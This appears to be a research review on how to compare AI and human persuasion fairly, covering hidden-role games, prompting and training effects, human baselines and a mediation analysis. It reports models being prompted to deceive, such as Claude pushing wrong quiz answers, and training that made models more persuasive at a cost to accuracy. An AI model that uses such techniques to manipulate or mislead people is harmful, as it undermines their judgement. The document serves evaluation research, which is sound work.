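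A Mafia player who can't remember on day three whether he defended or accused Ana on day one lacks perfect recall, because the two histories belong to the same information set for him even though his own actions differed. A player with perfect recall doesn't necessarily know everything, and may still believe a lie he remembers word for word.

A transcript in the prompt gives a model near-perfect recall of the moves, but it may leave out the model's earlier private reasoning. If an agent decided on day one to befriend Ana and betray her on day three, a transcript without that reasoning would show the friendly messages but not the plan. Forgetting the plan can ruin the deception, even though a private plan doesn't count as a move in game theory.

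A language model can usually take in the whole record of a game, but using it well is harder. The AI games of Mafia that Kao and colleagues studied averaged roughly 39,000 tokens, and even the older open models in the next experiment accept about 128,000. However, language models from 2023 and 2024 often missed facts in the middle of a long text that they could find easily at its beginning or end. Developers also shorten records, so an agent may have only a recent extract or its own summary. The WhatsApp agent that Gressel and colleagues built sometimes forgot participants' names, which shows that an AI persuader's recall can be worse than a person's.

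### Adding a memory in Secret Hitler

Secret Hitler is a hidden-role game in which it helps to keep good records. In the five-player version, three liberals face a fascist and "Hitler", who know each other's roles. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president secretly draws three policy cards and discards one, and the chancellor enacts one of the remaining two. The liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three fascist policies have been enacted. Liberals therefore want to remember who voted for whom and what each president and chancellor said about their cards.

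In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) tested whether an internal memory helped Llama 3.3 70B, an open model much weaker than current ones. The model played against four simple programs that chose their moves using reputation scores and used a language model to write their chat messages. With the memory, its win rate rose from 55.8% to 56.5%. But when it played as a liberal, its accuracy at naming the other players' roles fell from 43.1% to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% expected from random guessing.

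This is weak evidence that memory doesn't matter. With just over 100 games per version, the margin of error on a difference in win rates is about 14 percentage points, and even 300 games would leave it at about eight. More importantly, even without the added memory, every prompt contained the last 100 entries of the public game log and the recent discussion. The memory added only the model's own earlier thoughts, apparently cut to the last 1,000 characters. These may have helped little in a game of about eight rounds, and a wrong suspicion from round two could have stayed in the memory for the rest of the game.

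The larger loss in Bauer's summary, up to 23.2% in fascist roles, came from having the model reason step by step before acting and was unrelated to memory.

Another experiment suggests that poor judgement limited the models more than poor recall. Bauer placed the models near the end of games between skilled people and compared their votes with the human experts' votes. Llama 3.3 70B had the game log but agreed with the experts about 60% of the time, compared with 54% for random votes. A program following a strategy guide agreed about 85% of the time. Its voting rule evidently needed little memory, since its liberals always voted yes.

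In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models*, Hansteen Izora and Teuscher (2025) also had agents play Secret Hitler. They found that the agents considered the mental states of at least two other players in 85% of their decisions, but struggled with subtler deception. This result concerns reasoning about others, so it doesn't settle how much a better memory would help.

A proper test of recall would remove the log itself, or compare games long enough for the log to overflow. It should also use a current model, since a stronger one might notice contradictions in the log that Llama 3.3 missed.

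### What people forget in repeated games

Most experiments on memory and strategy use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can reward cooperation and punish defection if they remember it. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* explains that a player with no memory can only use a strategy that ignores the past.

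People are bad at remembering what their partners did. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* describes an earlier experiment by Stevens and colleagues in which people made many errors when they had to track just the last action of each partner. Memories fade with time, and new information interferes with old.

*A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* estimates how fast people forget what their partners did. The researchers fitted several models to people's choices in groups of different sizes. The best model assumed gradual forgetting and implied that the memory of a choice was almost gone after about ten trials. It fitted only slightly better than the runner-up, and the researchers inferred forgetting from choices without testing memory directly. Ten trials is short compared with a three-hour game of Diplomacy, although a betrayal in that game is much more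 memorable than one move in a laboratory task.

People also attribute actions to the wrong game or partner. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* models this as a fixed probability that a player swaps what happened in two games played side by side. The swap matters only when one partner cooperated and the other defected, because the player may punish the one who cooperated and trust the one who defected. In Diplomacy, confusing Austria's promise with Italy's would have the same effect.

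Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, controlled how much people could remember. They divided 368 students into groups of eight and had them play 150 rounds, each time against a random, anonymous member of the group. Before each choice, the screen displayed what the two players had done in their last zero, one, two, three or four meetings. The students couldn't tell who they were playing, so they couldn't add to this history from memory.

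Without any history, cooperation fell to about 10%. With at least one past meeting on screen, it ended above 50%. It peaked at about 60% with two meetings, significantly higher than with four. Ma and colleagues explain the peak with a formula for the chance that a conditional cooperator, someone who responds to the partner's record, will cooperate with another:

P = (n / L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L)

L is the number of remembered meetings and n is the number in which the partner cooperated. The fitted α is about 0.097 and σ about 0.30. If the partner has always cooperated, the first factor is 1 and confidence grows with the length of the record, with P rising from 70% after one meeting to 91% after two and 99% after four. If the partner cooperated half the time, a longer record makes forgiveness harder, and P falls from about 80% after two meetings to 76% after four.

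These figures measure cooperation rather than manipulation, so they can't be used to estimate how many more votes an AI wins by remembering. But most of the benefit came from the first remembered meeting, so a person who remembers only the gist of the last few turns may be less handicapped against an AI with the full record than the difference in storage suggests. The experiment also shows that giving people a record changes how they treat one another, which matters when an experimenter uses a record as a control.

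### Giving people the record, or taking it from the agent

An experimenter can equalize recall by giving the human players a searchable transcript, a place for notes and an automatic table of votes. Alternatively, the experimenter can shorten the agent's history so that it also loses access to earlier parts of the game.

Helping the humans remember is usually better than limiting the model's memory, because nobody knows how to make a model forget as a person does. Shortening the model's history removes everything before a certain message and keeps the rest word for word, whereas people forget the wording quickly but may remember for hours that Italy betrayed them. An agent with a shortened history might introduce itself twice or deny a promise that everyone else remembers, and a loss caused by these mistakes would reveal little about its skill at manipulation. The experimenter would also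 have to choose how much to cut, which could determine who wins.

Cutting the history is still a useful additional test. If an agent wins just as often with only the last two days of a Mafia game in its prompt, its lead probably doesn't come from long-range recall.

The table for human players should contain only facts that anyone could copy from the log, such as who voted for whom. Software that also highlights suspicious contradictions would do some of the players' analysis for them. Promises are harder to tabulate than votes because somebody has to decide whether "I'll probably back you" counts as a promise. Players could make that judgement themselves by marking the promises they want to track.

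Even if people and an AI agent share the same record of a game, their access is unequal when people have no time to read it. At 240 words per minute, a person would need about two hours to reread an AI Mafia game of average length in Kao and colleagues' study. The day phase lasted two and a half minutes, in which a person could read 600 words if they wrote nothing. The agent reads the whole log as part of producing a reply. Experimenters could stop the clock between rounds to let people consult the record, and pause the agent during that time.

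None of this may be necessary in short contests. A person could reread a human Mafia game of average length from the same comparison in under two minutes. In a 14-minute chat about pensions, most of the conversation is still on the screen or a short scroll away.

Researchers could test whether recall matters by giving the transcript and vote table to a random half of the human players. They should score separately whether those players become better at spotting liars and whether they change more of the other players' votes. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) separates these skills for AI agents, using some tasks to test whether an agent can infer hidden roles and others to test whether its messages change group decisions. A record should directly help players spot a liar, but they would still have to convince everyone else.

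### Past games and opponent profiles

Players can also bring in outside information from web searches, profiles of their opponents and notes on earlier games. An agent with perfect recall of the current game has no access to earlier games unless someone supplies that information, so experimenters should control outside information separately from recall.

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) gave agents notes on past games of Avalon, in which a good majority tries to complete missions while a hidden evil minority sabotages them. Five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 games in a row under fixed names, with new random roles each time. They had the full discussion and voting record of the current game, and they carried over their last three self-assessments and a growing set of observations about each player from earlier games.

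The agents cited earlier games 105 times in their discussions. The two players with the best reputations after 20 games later got about 46% more places on missions than the two with the worst. But all five players were the same model, so they may have differed little in character. The agents wrote their observations after learning everyone's role, and the roles heavily influenced what they wrote. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil. A player who happened to draw good roles early on could therefore have gained a good reputation by luck and kept benefiting from it. By game 35, some of the agents were warning one another about relying on past games.

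Anonymity removes this advantage, as it did in Cicero's Diplomacy league. A study of who exploits a reputation better should keep the players' names and give both sides the same history.

Information about the opponent can reverse the result of a comparison. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, people did 11% better than OpenAI's o1-preview when persuaders had to discover the other party's preferences. When the researchers supplied the preferences, the model did better than people. An experiment that gives both sides a profile may therefore favour the AI, because it removes the part of the task that people do best, knowing what to ask. Since o1-preview dates from 2024, a current model might win both versions, but researchers would have to test both to show this.

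Allowing web search for both sides doesn't give them equal access to information if a model can read ten pages while a person opens one. Banning it for both is simpler but hard to enforce when people take part from home.

### Personal data in human and AI debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave some human and AI debaters personal data about their opponents. They recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent had six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

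Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The analysis compares the odds that they ended up closer to their opponent's side. The table below sets the odds for debates between two people without personal data at 1.00. The last column and the bottom row are ratios of the published estimates.

| Opponent's access | Human opponent | GPT-4 opponent | GPT-4 relative to human |
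|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Personal data | 0.84 | 1.81 | About 2.15 |
| Effect of the data | 0.84 | 1.49 | About 1.8 |

In the best-known result, GPT-4 with the data had 1.81 times the odds of humans without it, which means it was the more persuasive debater in 64.4% of the pairings that weren't ties. When neither side had the data, GPT-4's odds were 1.22 times the humans', a difference that could easily be chance. When both sides had it, GPT-4's odds were about 2.15 times the humans', with a rough interval of 1.4 to 3.3 reconstructed from the published ones. GPT-4's lead therefore looks larger when both sides have the data than when only GPT-4 does, because the data seemed to make people slightly less persuasive, although that effect could also be chance.

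Because of a calculation error, the original paper reported that the data had significantly improved GPT-4's performance. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, put the improvement at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. They still conclude that GPT-4 used the data more effectively than people did. The most direct evidence is the ratio of the data's effect on GPT-4 to its effect on people, which is 1.8 (bottom right corner of the table). This evidence is borderline, because the ratio's interval runs from roughly 1.0 to 3.1.

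GPT-4 wrote shorter texts than the human debaters, so length doesn't explain its lead. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. The data didn't noticeably change GPT-4's style, but Salvi and colleagues suspect that it changed which issues GPT-4 raised. If so, GPT-4 was choosing arguments to suit the listener, which is a manipulation skill.

The human debaters who received the same six facts got no extra time to use them. They had four minutes to read the facts, work out what they implied and write an opening argument. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have held them back. The researchers also told GPT-4 to use the information "astutely" to persuade its opponent, so a fair comparison would require equally clear instructions for people.

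They took more care over outside help, banning AI tools and excluding 20 debates in which a participant showed signs of AI use or plagiarism, such as an implausible number of words per minute.

A repeat of the experiment could give everyone the profile five minutes before the debate begins. If the human debaters then gained as much from the data as GPT-4 did, the original gap would reflect reading and planning speed. If they still gained nothing, there would be stronger evidence that GPT-4 is better at choosing arguments for a particular person.

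## Prompting, preparation and other elicitation effort

Unequal preparation can bias a comparison even when both sides type at the same speed and can read the same record. The result will exaggerate an AI agent's skill if engineers tune the agent for months and test it against a volunteer who first saw the topic a minute earlier, but will understate it if the agent gets a one-line prompt and faces a debater who has prepared for weeks.

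Two sets of British experiments suggest how large the effect could be. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaders moved attitudes by 8.3 percentage points with a basic prompt and 10.6 with a better one. The human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 ranged from 4.7 points (ordinary members of the public) to 9.7 (coached debaters). Setting the better prompt against the public gives AI a lead of 5.9 points, while setting the basic prompt against the coached debaters puts the people 1.4 points ahead. (The experiments used different models and issues, so these pairings are only illustrations.)

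Differences in how studies are set up may also explain why they disagree about whether AI or humans persuade better. In the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. But that figure comes from only twelve estimates, and a formula with several factors can fit so few points fairly well by chance.

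### What prompting and training add to a model

The 2025 experiments tested a basic prompt, which named no strategy, and seven others. The request for facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from the basic prompt's 8.3 points to 10.6, a gain of 27%. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Fitting the argument to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing both did worse than the basic prompt, although both strategies have good reputations. An experimenter who chose a prompt based on the theory of persuasion could therefore have made the AI less persuasive.

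Hackenburg and colleagues also tried *post-training*, which is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text. They had two open Llama models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which added a negligible 0.26 points. Then they trained a separate "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3, or about 32%. (No human could draft 12 replies in a live chat, so this kind of elicitation also depends on speed.)

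The paper's abstract gives a larger figure for post-training, a gain of up to 51%, but the main text doesn't identify the comparison behind it. This maximum is a poor guide to what persuasion training would add to a leading model. Among the commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, or about 6%, perhaps because their drafts were more alike and so gave it less to choose from.

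Weak models may gain more from elicitation. With the reward model, the smaller Llama persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, made even small models significantly more persuasive.

Training that wasn't aimed at persuasion also affected how persuasive models were. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were probably the same size. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training would add 1.6 points. A paper that says it tested "GPT-4o" without giving the version therefore omits a detail that can change the result by about three points.

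Some of these gains came with a drop in accuracy. With the prompt that asked for facts, 62% of the claims made by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Even so, the comparison is uneven if the human persuaders have to stick to what they can verify and the AI doesn't.

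### Five groups of human persuaders

The human side of the 2026 experiments is the best evidence on how much the choice of opponents matters. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people with very different amounts of training, pay and preparation:

| Group (number of people) | Pay | Notice and paid preparation | Live practice | Feedback on results | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
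| Random laypeople (132) | £12/h; £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | None | None | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople (87) | £24/h; prizes; about £8 per conversation | 4 days | 3 hours | Only whether they had advanced | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140/h; prizes | 7 days | None | None | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30/h; prizes; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days; 8 hours | 1.5 hours | None | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
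| Coached elite debaters (43) | £30/h; prizes; about £10 per conversation | About 6 weeks; 16 hours | 7 hours | Results for each past conversation | 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7) |

The top four in each group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The payment per conversation was £15 multiplied by the person's effectiveness relative to the AI, so somebody half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50. This is a better incentive than a prize alone because it also rewards improvement by people with no chance of finishing near the top.

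The selected laypeople had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they voted on which issues everyone would argue about. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was a little over half its lead over random members of the public, so a headline about AI beating "humans" means little without a description of the humans. But the table can't isolate the effect of preparation, because the groups also differed in talent, pay and experience. The canvassers, for example, earned by far the most and had the most professional experience, but did about as well as the selected laypeople. They may have needed practice at persuading strangers by text, or their skills may depend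 on being face to face.

Averages can hide exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. Their method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional person. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's average at the 5% level, fewer than the 16 or so that chance would have produced if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

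### What coaching added

The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI and read its prompt. They could also reread their own conversations and see how far each one had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. They used it in two four-hour sessions.

After coaching, the debaters' persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The coaching may have done nothing, or it may have helped them about as much as the better prompt helped models in 2025. No debaters returned without coaching, so a real improvement could have come from having done the task about 20 times before.

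The gap between the debaters and the AI persuaders in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's 4.6 for uncoached debaters is smaller than 6.0 because it pools AI persuaders from three experiments.) This 1.9-point drop is almost twice the debaters' improvement, so some of it may reflect differences between the experiments.

The AI had benefited from much more feedback than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues gave it the strategy that had worked best in their 2025 comparison of eight prompts, which covered more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. The debaters didn't find out how persuasive they had been until they were coached. If the best prompt helped the newer models as much as it had helped the older ones, by about 2.3 points, it would account for half of the AI's 4.6-point lead over the uncoached debaters. This is only a rough estimate, because a newer model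 might use facts without being told to.

Sharing the winning strategy with people is easy, but it may not help them much. The coached debaters made more factual claims after reading the AI's prompt, but they did not clearly do better. They still had to type those facts themselves, which is consistent with their tie against the constrained AI.

A different style probably wouldn't have closed the gap either. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. But the persuaders chose their own styles, so this isn't a fair test of the styles themselves.

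### Paid persuaders in a quiz

Some researchers have tried to rule out weak human effort by paying persuaders for results. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with 1,242 Americans. Quiz takers earned bonuses for correct answers, while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose either a right or a wrong answer. They chose the answer Claude argued for in 67.5% of cases, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%.

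The incentive was fairly weak. Each participant received £5, and the best 50 of the 354 human persuaders received another £10, so the average bonus was about £1.40. The experiment had no unpaid or flat-rate group, so it can't show whether the bonus made anybody try harder. Hackenburg and colleagues later modelled the pay of their random laypeople on this scheme, and those laypeople were the weakest of their five groups. The result is good evidence that Claude out-persuaded ordinary people who had some reason to try, but Liu and colleagues go too far in suggesting that such a result would rule out a weak comparison group.

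Claude had more detailed preparation. Its prompt described the quiz as a game in which the partner had agreed to be lied to, and forbade disclaimers. These instructions matter for measuring deception because a model that refuses to lie will score badly even if it could lie well. The prompt also told Claude to be concise, casual and occasionally careless with punctuation, but it still wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders.

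The choice of model mattered too. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was better than people at pushing wrong answers but not significantly better overall. On the questions that both experiments used, Claude's success rate was 67.2%, DeepSeek's 62.6% and the human persuaders' 59.3%. (The human figures came from the first experiment, so nobody randomly assigned quiz takers between DeepSeek and a person.)

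Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude won partly because it sounded certain, using words such as "absolutely" and "completely". If so, a one-line tip to use such words might have given human persuaders some of the same advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders won while using fewer such words than people did, so the tip might not help in a debate about policy.

### What a study should report

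To judge whether a comparison was fair, readers need to know how both sides prepared. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 reporting criteria for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Most of its criteria on elicitation would also work for tests of persuasion.

A report comparing a model with people should give the model's exact version, the safeguards that were active, the prompts, any tools or extra training, the limits on time and text, and whether researchers picked the best of several answers. For the people, it should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what motivated them. It should also give the time and resources they had, how long they actually spent, and any differences between their test and the model's. Participants who lack time, tools or motivation provide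 too low a baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

McCaslin and colleagues credit much of their advice on human participants to a 2025 paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues. This advice includes choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. If 19 canvassers from one firm hold a thousand conversations, the sample still includes only 19 canvassers, all from that firm. The advice also includes reporting human and AI results with comparable measures of uncertainty and disclosing when people took a shortened test.

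Developers' own reports often omit recommended details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from that spring with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

For persuasion, I would add the number of prompts researchers tried, the number of scored conversations they used to choose among them, and what feedback the human persuaders received. The standard doesn't strictly require researchers to report the hours they spent preparing the model, although its invented example of good reporting includes them. In that example, six researchers spend eight weeks drawing out the model's abilities. A companion example gives 15 human experts eight hours to take the test and lists no practice. Both examples meet the standard, which covers how well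 researchers report a test, not whether the test was fair.

### Ways to measure equal effort

Preparation is hard to compare in hours, though they seem like the natural unit. The 56 debaters each did about eight hours of paid research, or roughly 450 hours in total. On the AI side, it's unclear whose hours to count. An engineer may write a prompt in an afternoon, but only after thousands of people have spent time in the conversations that showed which prompt worked. The hours also have different effects, because research teaches one debater facts that the model probably already knows, while work on a prompt improves every copy of the model.

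Preparation can be compared by cost, but the total depends on which expenses are counted. At £30 an hour, the debaters' research cost about £13,400 and the coaching sessions another £10,300. The 91,000 conversations from 2025 lasted about nine minutes each, so at £12 an hour the persuadees' time would have cost about £164,000. By that measure, the AI had almost seven times the budget. But those experiments also tested model size and training, and anyone can now copy the most successful prompt for free. Cost is a poor guide to people's preparation too, as the canvassers' £140 an hour shows.

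Matching the number of feedback rounds is more promising, because it gives both sides the same chance to learn from results. But one conversation provides very little information. Suppose scores vary for reasons unrelated to the persuader with a standard deviation of 20 points, roughly the value implied by the width of the published intervals. A debater who tries one tactic in ten conversations and another in ten more would estimate the difference between them with a standard error of about nine points (20 × √(2/10)). The best prompt's advantage was only 2.3 points, so the debater would almost never detect an improvement of that size from 20 rounds of feedback.

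Raising the number of conversations for both sides helps only the AI, because one person would need more than ten years of full-time work to hold 91,000 conversations of 14 minutes each. Researchers could instead pool results from many people and teach everyone what they learn, as they do when they search for a prompt. Even then, a person may need weeks to change a habit, while a model can apply a new instruction in its next message.

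The remaining option is to give each side whatever helps until further effort stops making a difference, then compare their best results. This suits someone who wants to know whether a well-funded campaign should hire people or use AI. But it's hard to tell when either side has reached its limit. In 2025, a researcher who tried only imitation training would have wrongly concluded that training couldn't make the Llama models more persuasive, since using a reward model did. The coaching tool's small effect is similarly weak evidence of how much people would improve with a year of practice and regular feedback.

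Picking the best set-up after seeing the results also exaggerates how good it is, because some of its success was luck. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by using a statistical model to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, without giving it the outcomes of the conversations it was ranking. The 500 conversations it ranked highest moved attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average conversation. Researchers could similarly choose their human champions using one set of conversations and score them using another.

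Since no single measure of effort works, researchers would learn more by varying the effort on both sides. They could test an AI with a basic prompt and with a carefully chosen one against both novices and trained persuaders, using the same issues and the same pool of persuadees. If the AI won all four pairings, its lead wouldn't depend on which of those levels of preparation were compared. If it lost to the trained persuaders with the basic prompt but beat them with the better one, the winner would depend on which pairing counted as equal effort.

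## What a matched comparison measures and what it leaves out

An experiment's *estimand* is the exact quantity that researchers want it to estimate. The question "How much better is AI than people at manipulation?" doesn't specify an estimand, because the answer depends on how fast and how much the AI writes. An ordinary contest therefore gives a different answer from a *matched condition*, a test arm in which the AI and the human face the same limit or have the same resource.

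### Splitting AI's lead in two

Write Y(a, m) for the average change in attitude when persuader a writes at throughput m. The persuader is an AI or a human. Throughput is either "fast", meaning the AI's usual long and immediate messages, or "slow", meaning about 50 words every minute and a half. An ordinary contest estimates Y(AI, fast) − Y(human, slow), which splits into two parts:

Y(AI, fast) − Y(human, slow) = [Y(AI, fast) − Y(AI, slow)] + [Y(AI, slow) − Y(human, slow)]

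The first bracket is the throughput term, the persuasive effect the AI loses when it has to write like a human. The second is the matched gap, the lead it keeps under that limit. The matched gap comes closest of these quantities to measuring a difference in manipulation skill, but it also reflects any differences in knowledge and preparation.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured all three quantities in one experiment comparing AI with coached debaters. The AI led by 4.1 percentage points, the throughput term was 4.2 and the matched gap was 0.0, so by this split throughput accounts for the whole lead. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

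The lead against uncoached debaters was 6.0 points, but that experiment had no constrained AI. Subtracting the 4.2 points from the later experiment leaves a matched gap of 1.8 points. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly −0.1 to 3.7.

Other calculations give smaller gaps. The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, who had improved by about 1.0 point since the first experiment, so it should beat uncoached debaters by about 1.0 point. Using the pooled lead of 4.6 points over uncoached debaters gives a gap of only 0.4. The published figures imply that the unconstrained AI did about 0.9 points better in the first experiment than in the second, and the subtraction that gives 1.8 counts this difference as if it were skill.

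The same subtraction works for the other groups, using the pooled leads:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead | Throughput term | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 pp | 4.2 pp | About 4.0 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 pp | 4.2 pp | About 1.7 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 5.6 pp | 4.2 pp | About 1.4 pp |
| Uncoached debaters | 4.6 pp | 4.2 pp | About 0.4 pp |
| Coached debaters | 4.1 pp | 4.2 pp | 0.0 pp (measured) |

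The throughput term is the same in every row because it compares AI with AI. It makes up about half of AI's lead over random laypeople and all of its lead over coached debaters, so the share of AI's advantage that comes from throughput depends on which humans it is compared with.

The table also uses the same definition of "slow" for everyone, although Hackenburg and colleagues based the limits on the debaters' averages. If laypeople write less than debaters do, an AI properly matched to laypeople would have to write less too, and its lead over them would probably be smaller than 4.0.

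The AI's lead also varied with the people being persuaded. The unconstrained AI led human persuaders by 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and by 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high (the 75th). Its lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). If extra facts are most persuasive to people who know few of them, a better-informed audience might reduce the throughput term.

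### The missing cell

With two kinds of persuader and two levels of throughput, there are four possible averages. Hackenburg and colleagues measured three of them for coached debaters:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI | About 9.7 pp | About 13.8 pp |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 pp | Not measured |

The missing cell is a human with an AI's throughput. With that number, the lead could be split another way:

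Y(AI, fast) − Y(human, slow) = [Y(AI, fast) − Y(human, fast)] + [Y(human, fast) − Y(human, slow)]

The total gap is still 4.1 points, but it may divide differently. If fast debaters moved attitudes by 11.7 points, throughput would account for 2.0 points of the gap, and the AI would lead by 2.1 at equal throughput. If they reached 13.8, throughput would again explain the whole gap. If they stayed at 9.7 because they had nothing useful to add, all 4.1 points would reflect a difference in what the two sides can do with a large amount of text.

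*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a finer division, proposed by VanderWeele, that separates these possibilities. It has four parts, one of which is zero here because "slow" is both the reference level and the humans' normal throughput. The other three are the matched gap, the gain a human would get from writing fast, and the extra gain an AI gets from the same increase. In the experiment, the last two add up to about 4.2 points, but dividing that total between them requires data from the missing cell.

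People might gain a little or a lot from making more claims. A debater may not know 37 good facts about the state pension, and the thirtieth may be much weaker than the third. But each of the coached debaters' claims may have counted for more than each of the AI's. If every doubling of claims added 2.6 points for people, as it roughly did for the AI, going from 4.6 claims to 37 (three doublings) would take the debaters to about 17.5 points, well above the AI's 13.8. That is probably far too optimistic, but it shows why we can't tell from a tie at low throughput who would win at high throughput.

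### Giving people an AI's throughput

Firestone recommends changing the conditions for people as well as for machines, and adapting a task to each when they can't do it the same way. In a live chat, a person who types 40 words per minute needs over seven minutes to write a 294-word message, so researchers would have to help that person.

The simplest way is to let debaters write a set of 300-word answers to common objections in advance, then choose, edit and send them during the chat. To prevent AI use, they could write under supervision on the experiment's own website and paste only from there. At ten words per minute, including time to think, 16 hours of writing would produce about 9,600 words, or about three answers for each of the ten issues. That isn't many, and a prepared answer may not fit what the persuadee has just said.

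Dictating to a typist or speech recognition software would let human debaters match the length of the AI's messages without preparing answers in advance. At 150 words per minute, a 294-word message takes about two minutes to dictate, so the debaters would still be slower than the AI.

A team could do the same. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, so six of them writing a paragraph each would produce over 300 words in that time. But six people also have more ideas than one, and they may contradict each other. Researchers should therefore test the same team at 50 words per message, to separate any gain from the extra text from a gain from teamwork.

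Typists and teams both produce long messages after a human delay, so the right opponent is an AI that writes long messages and waits just as long. An experiment that included this AI could also separate the effect of length from that of delay:

| | Short, delayed | Short, at once | Long, delayed | Long, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Constrained AI | New | New | Unconstrained AI |
| Human | Ordinary debater | Prepared text only | New: typist, team or prepared text | Prepared text only |

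Comparing the four AI arms shows the separate effects of length and delay. Comparing the four arms with a delay shows whether extra length helps an AI more than a person.

That last comparison needs a large sample because it is a difference between two differences. If scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two arms with 80% power takes about 1,600 conversations per arm. Detecting a 2-point difference in how much length helps each side takes about 3,100 per arm, or 12,500 in total. Paying persuadees £12 an hour for 14-minute conversations would cost about £35,000. In the long-message arm, one debater per conversation at £30 an hour would add £22,000, and a team of six would add £132,000, so prepared text or dictation is more practical.

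Zhao and colleagues varied length, but used models as both persuaders and targets. As the token limit rose, persuaders generally changed more of the target models' answers, especially on objective questions. This is a useful but limited hint about persuading people, who, unlike the models, can lose interest and leave the conversation.

### Controlled direct effects

Statisticians would call the matched gap a *controlled direct effect*. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. Here the treatment is an AI persuader instead of a human one, the mediator is throughput, and the outcome is the change in attitude.

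Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the idea with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect their disease or change how well the drug works. Comparing treated with untreated patients gives the drug's total effect, including whatever the aspirin does. To find the controlled direct effect, researchers give everybody the same dose of aspirin and compare the groups again. In the notation above:

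CDE(m) = average of [Y(AI, m) − Y(human, m)]

An experiment can estimate the effect of using an AI rather than a human persuader at a given throughput if it randomises both the persuader and the throughput. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the persuader but varied throughput only for the AI, so they could estimate this effect at human throughput but not at AI throughput.

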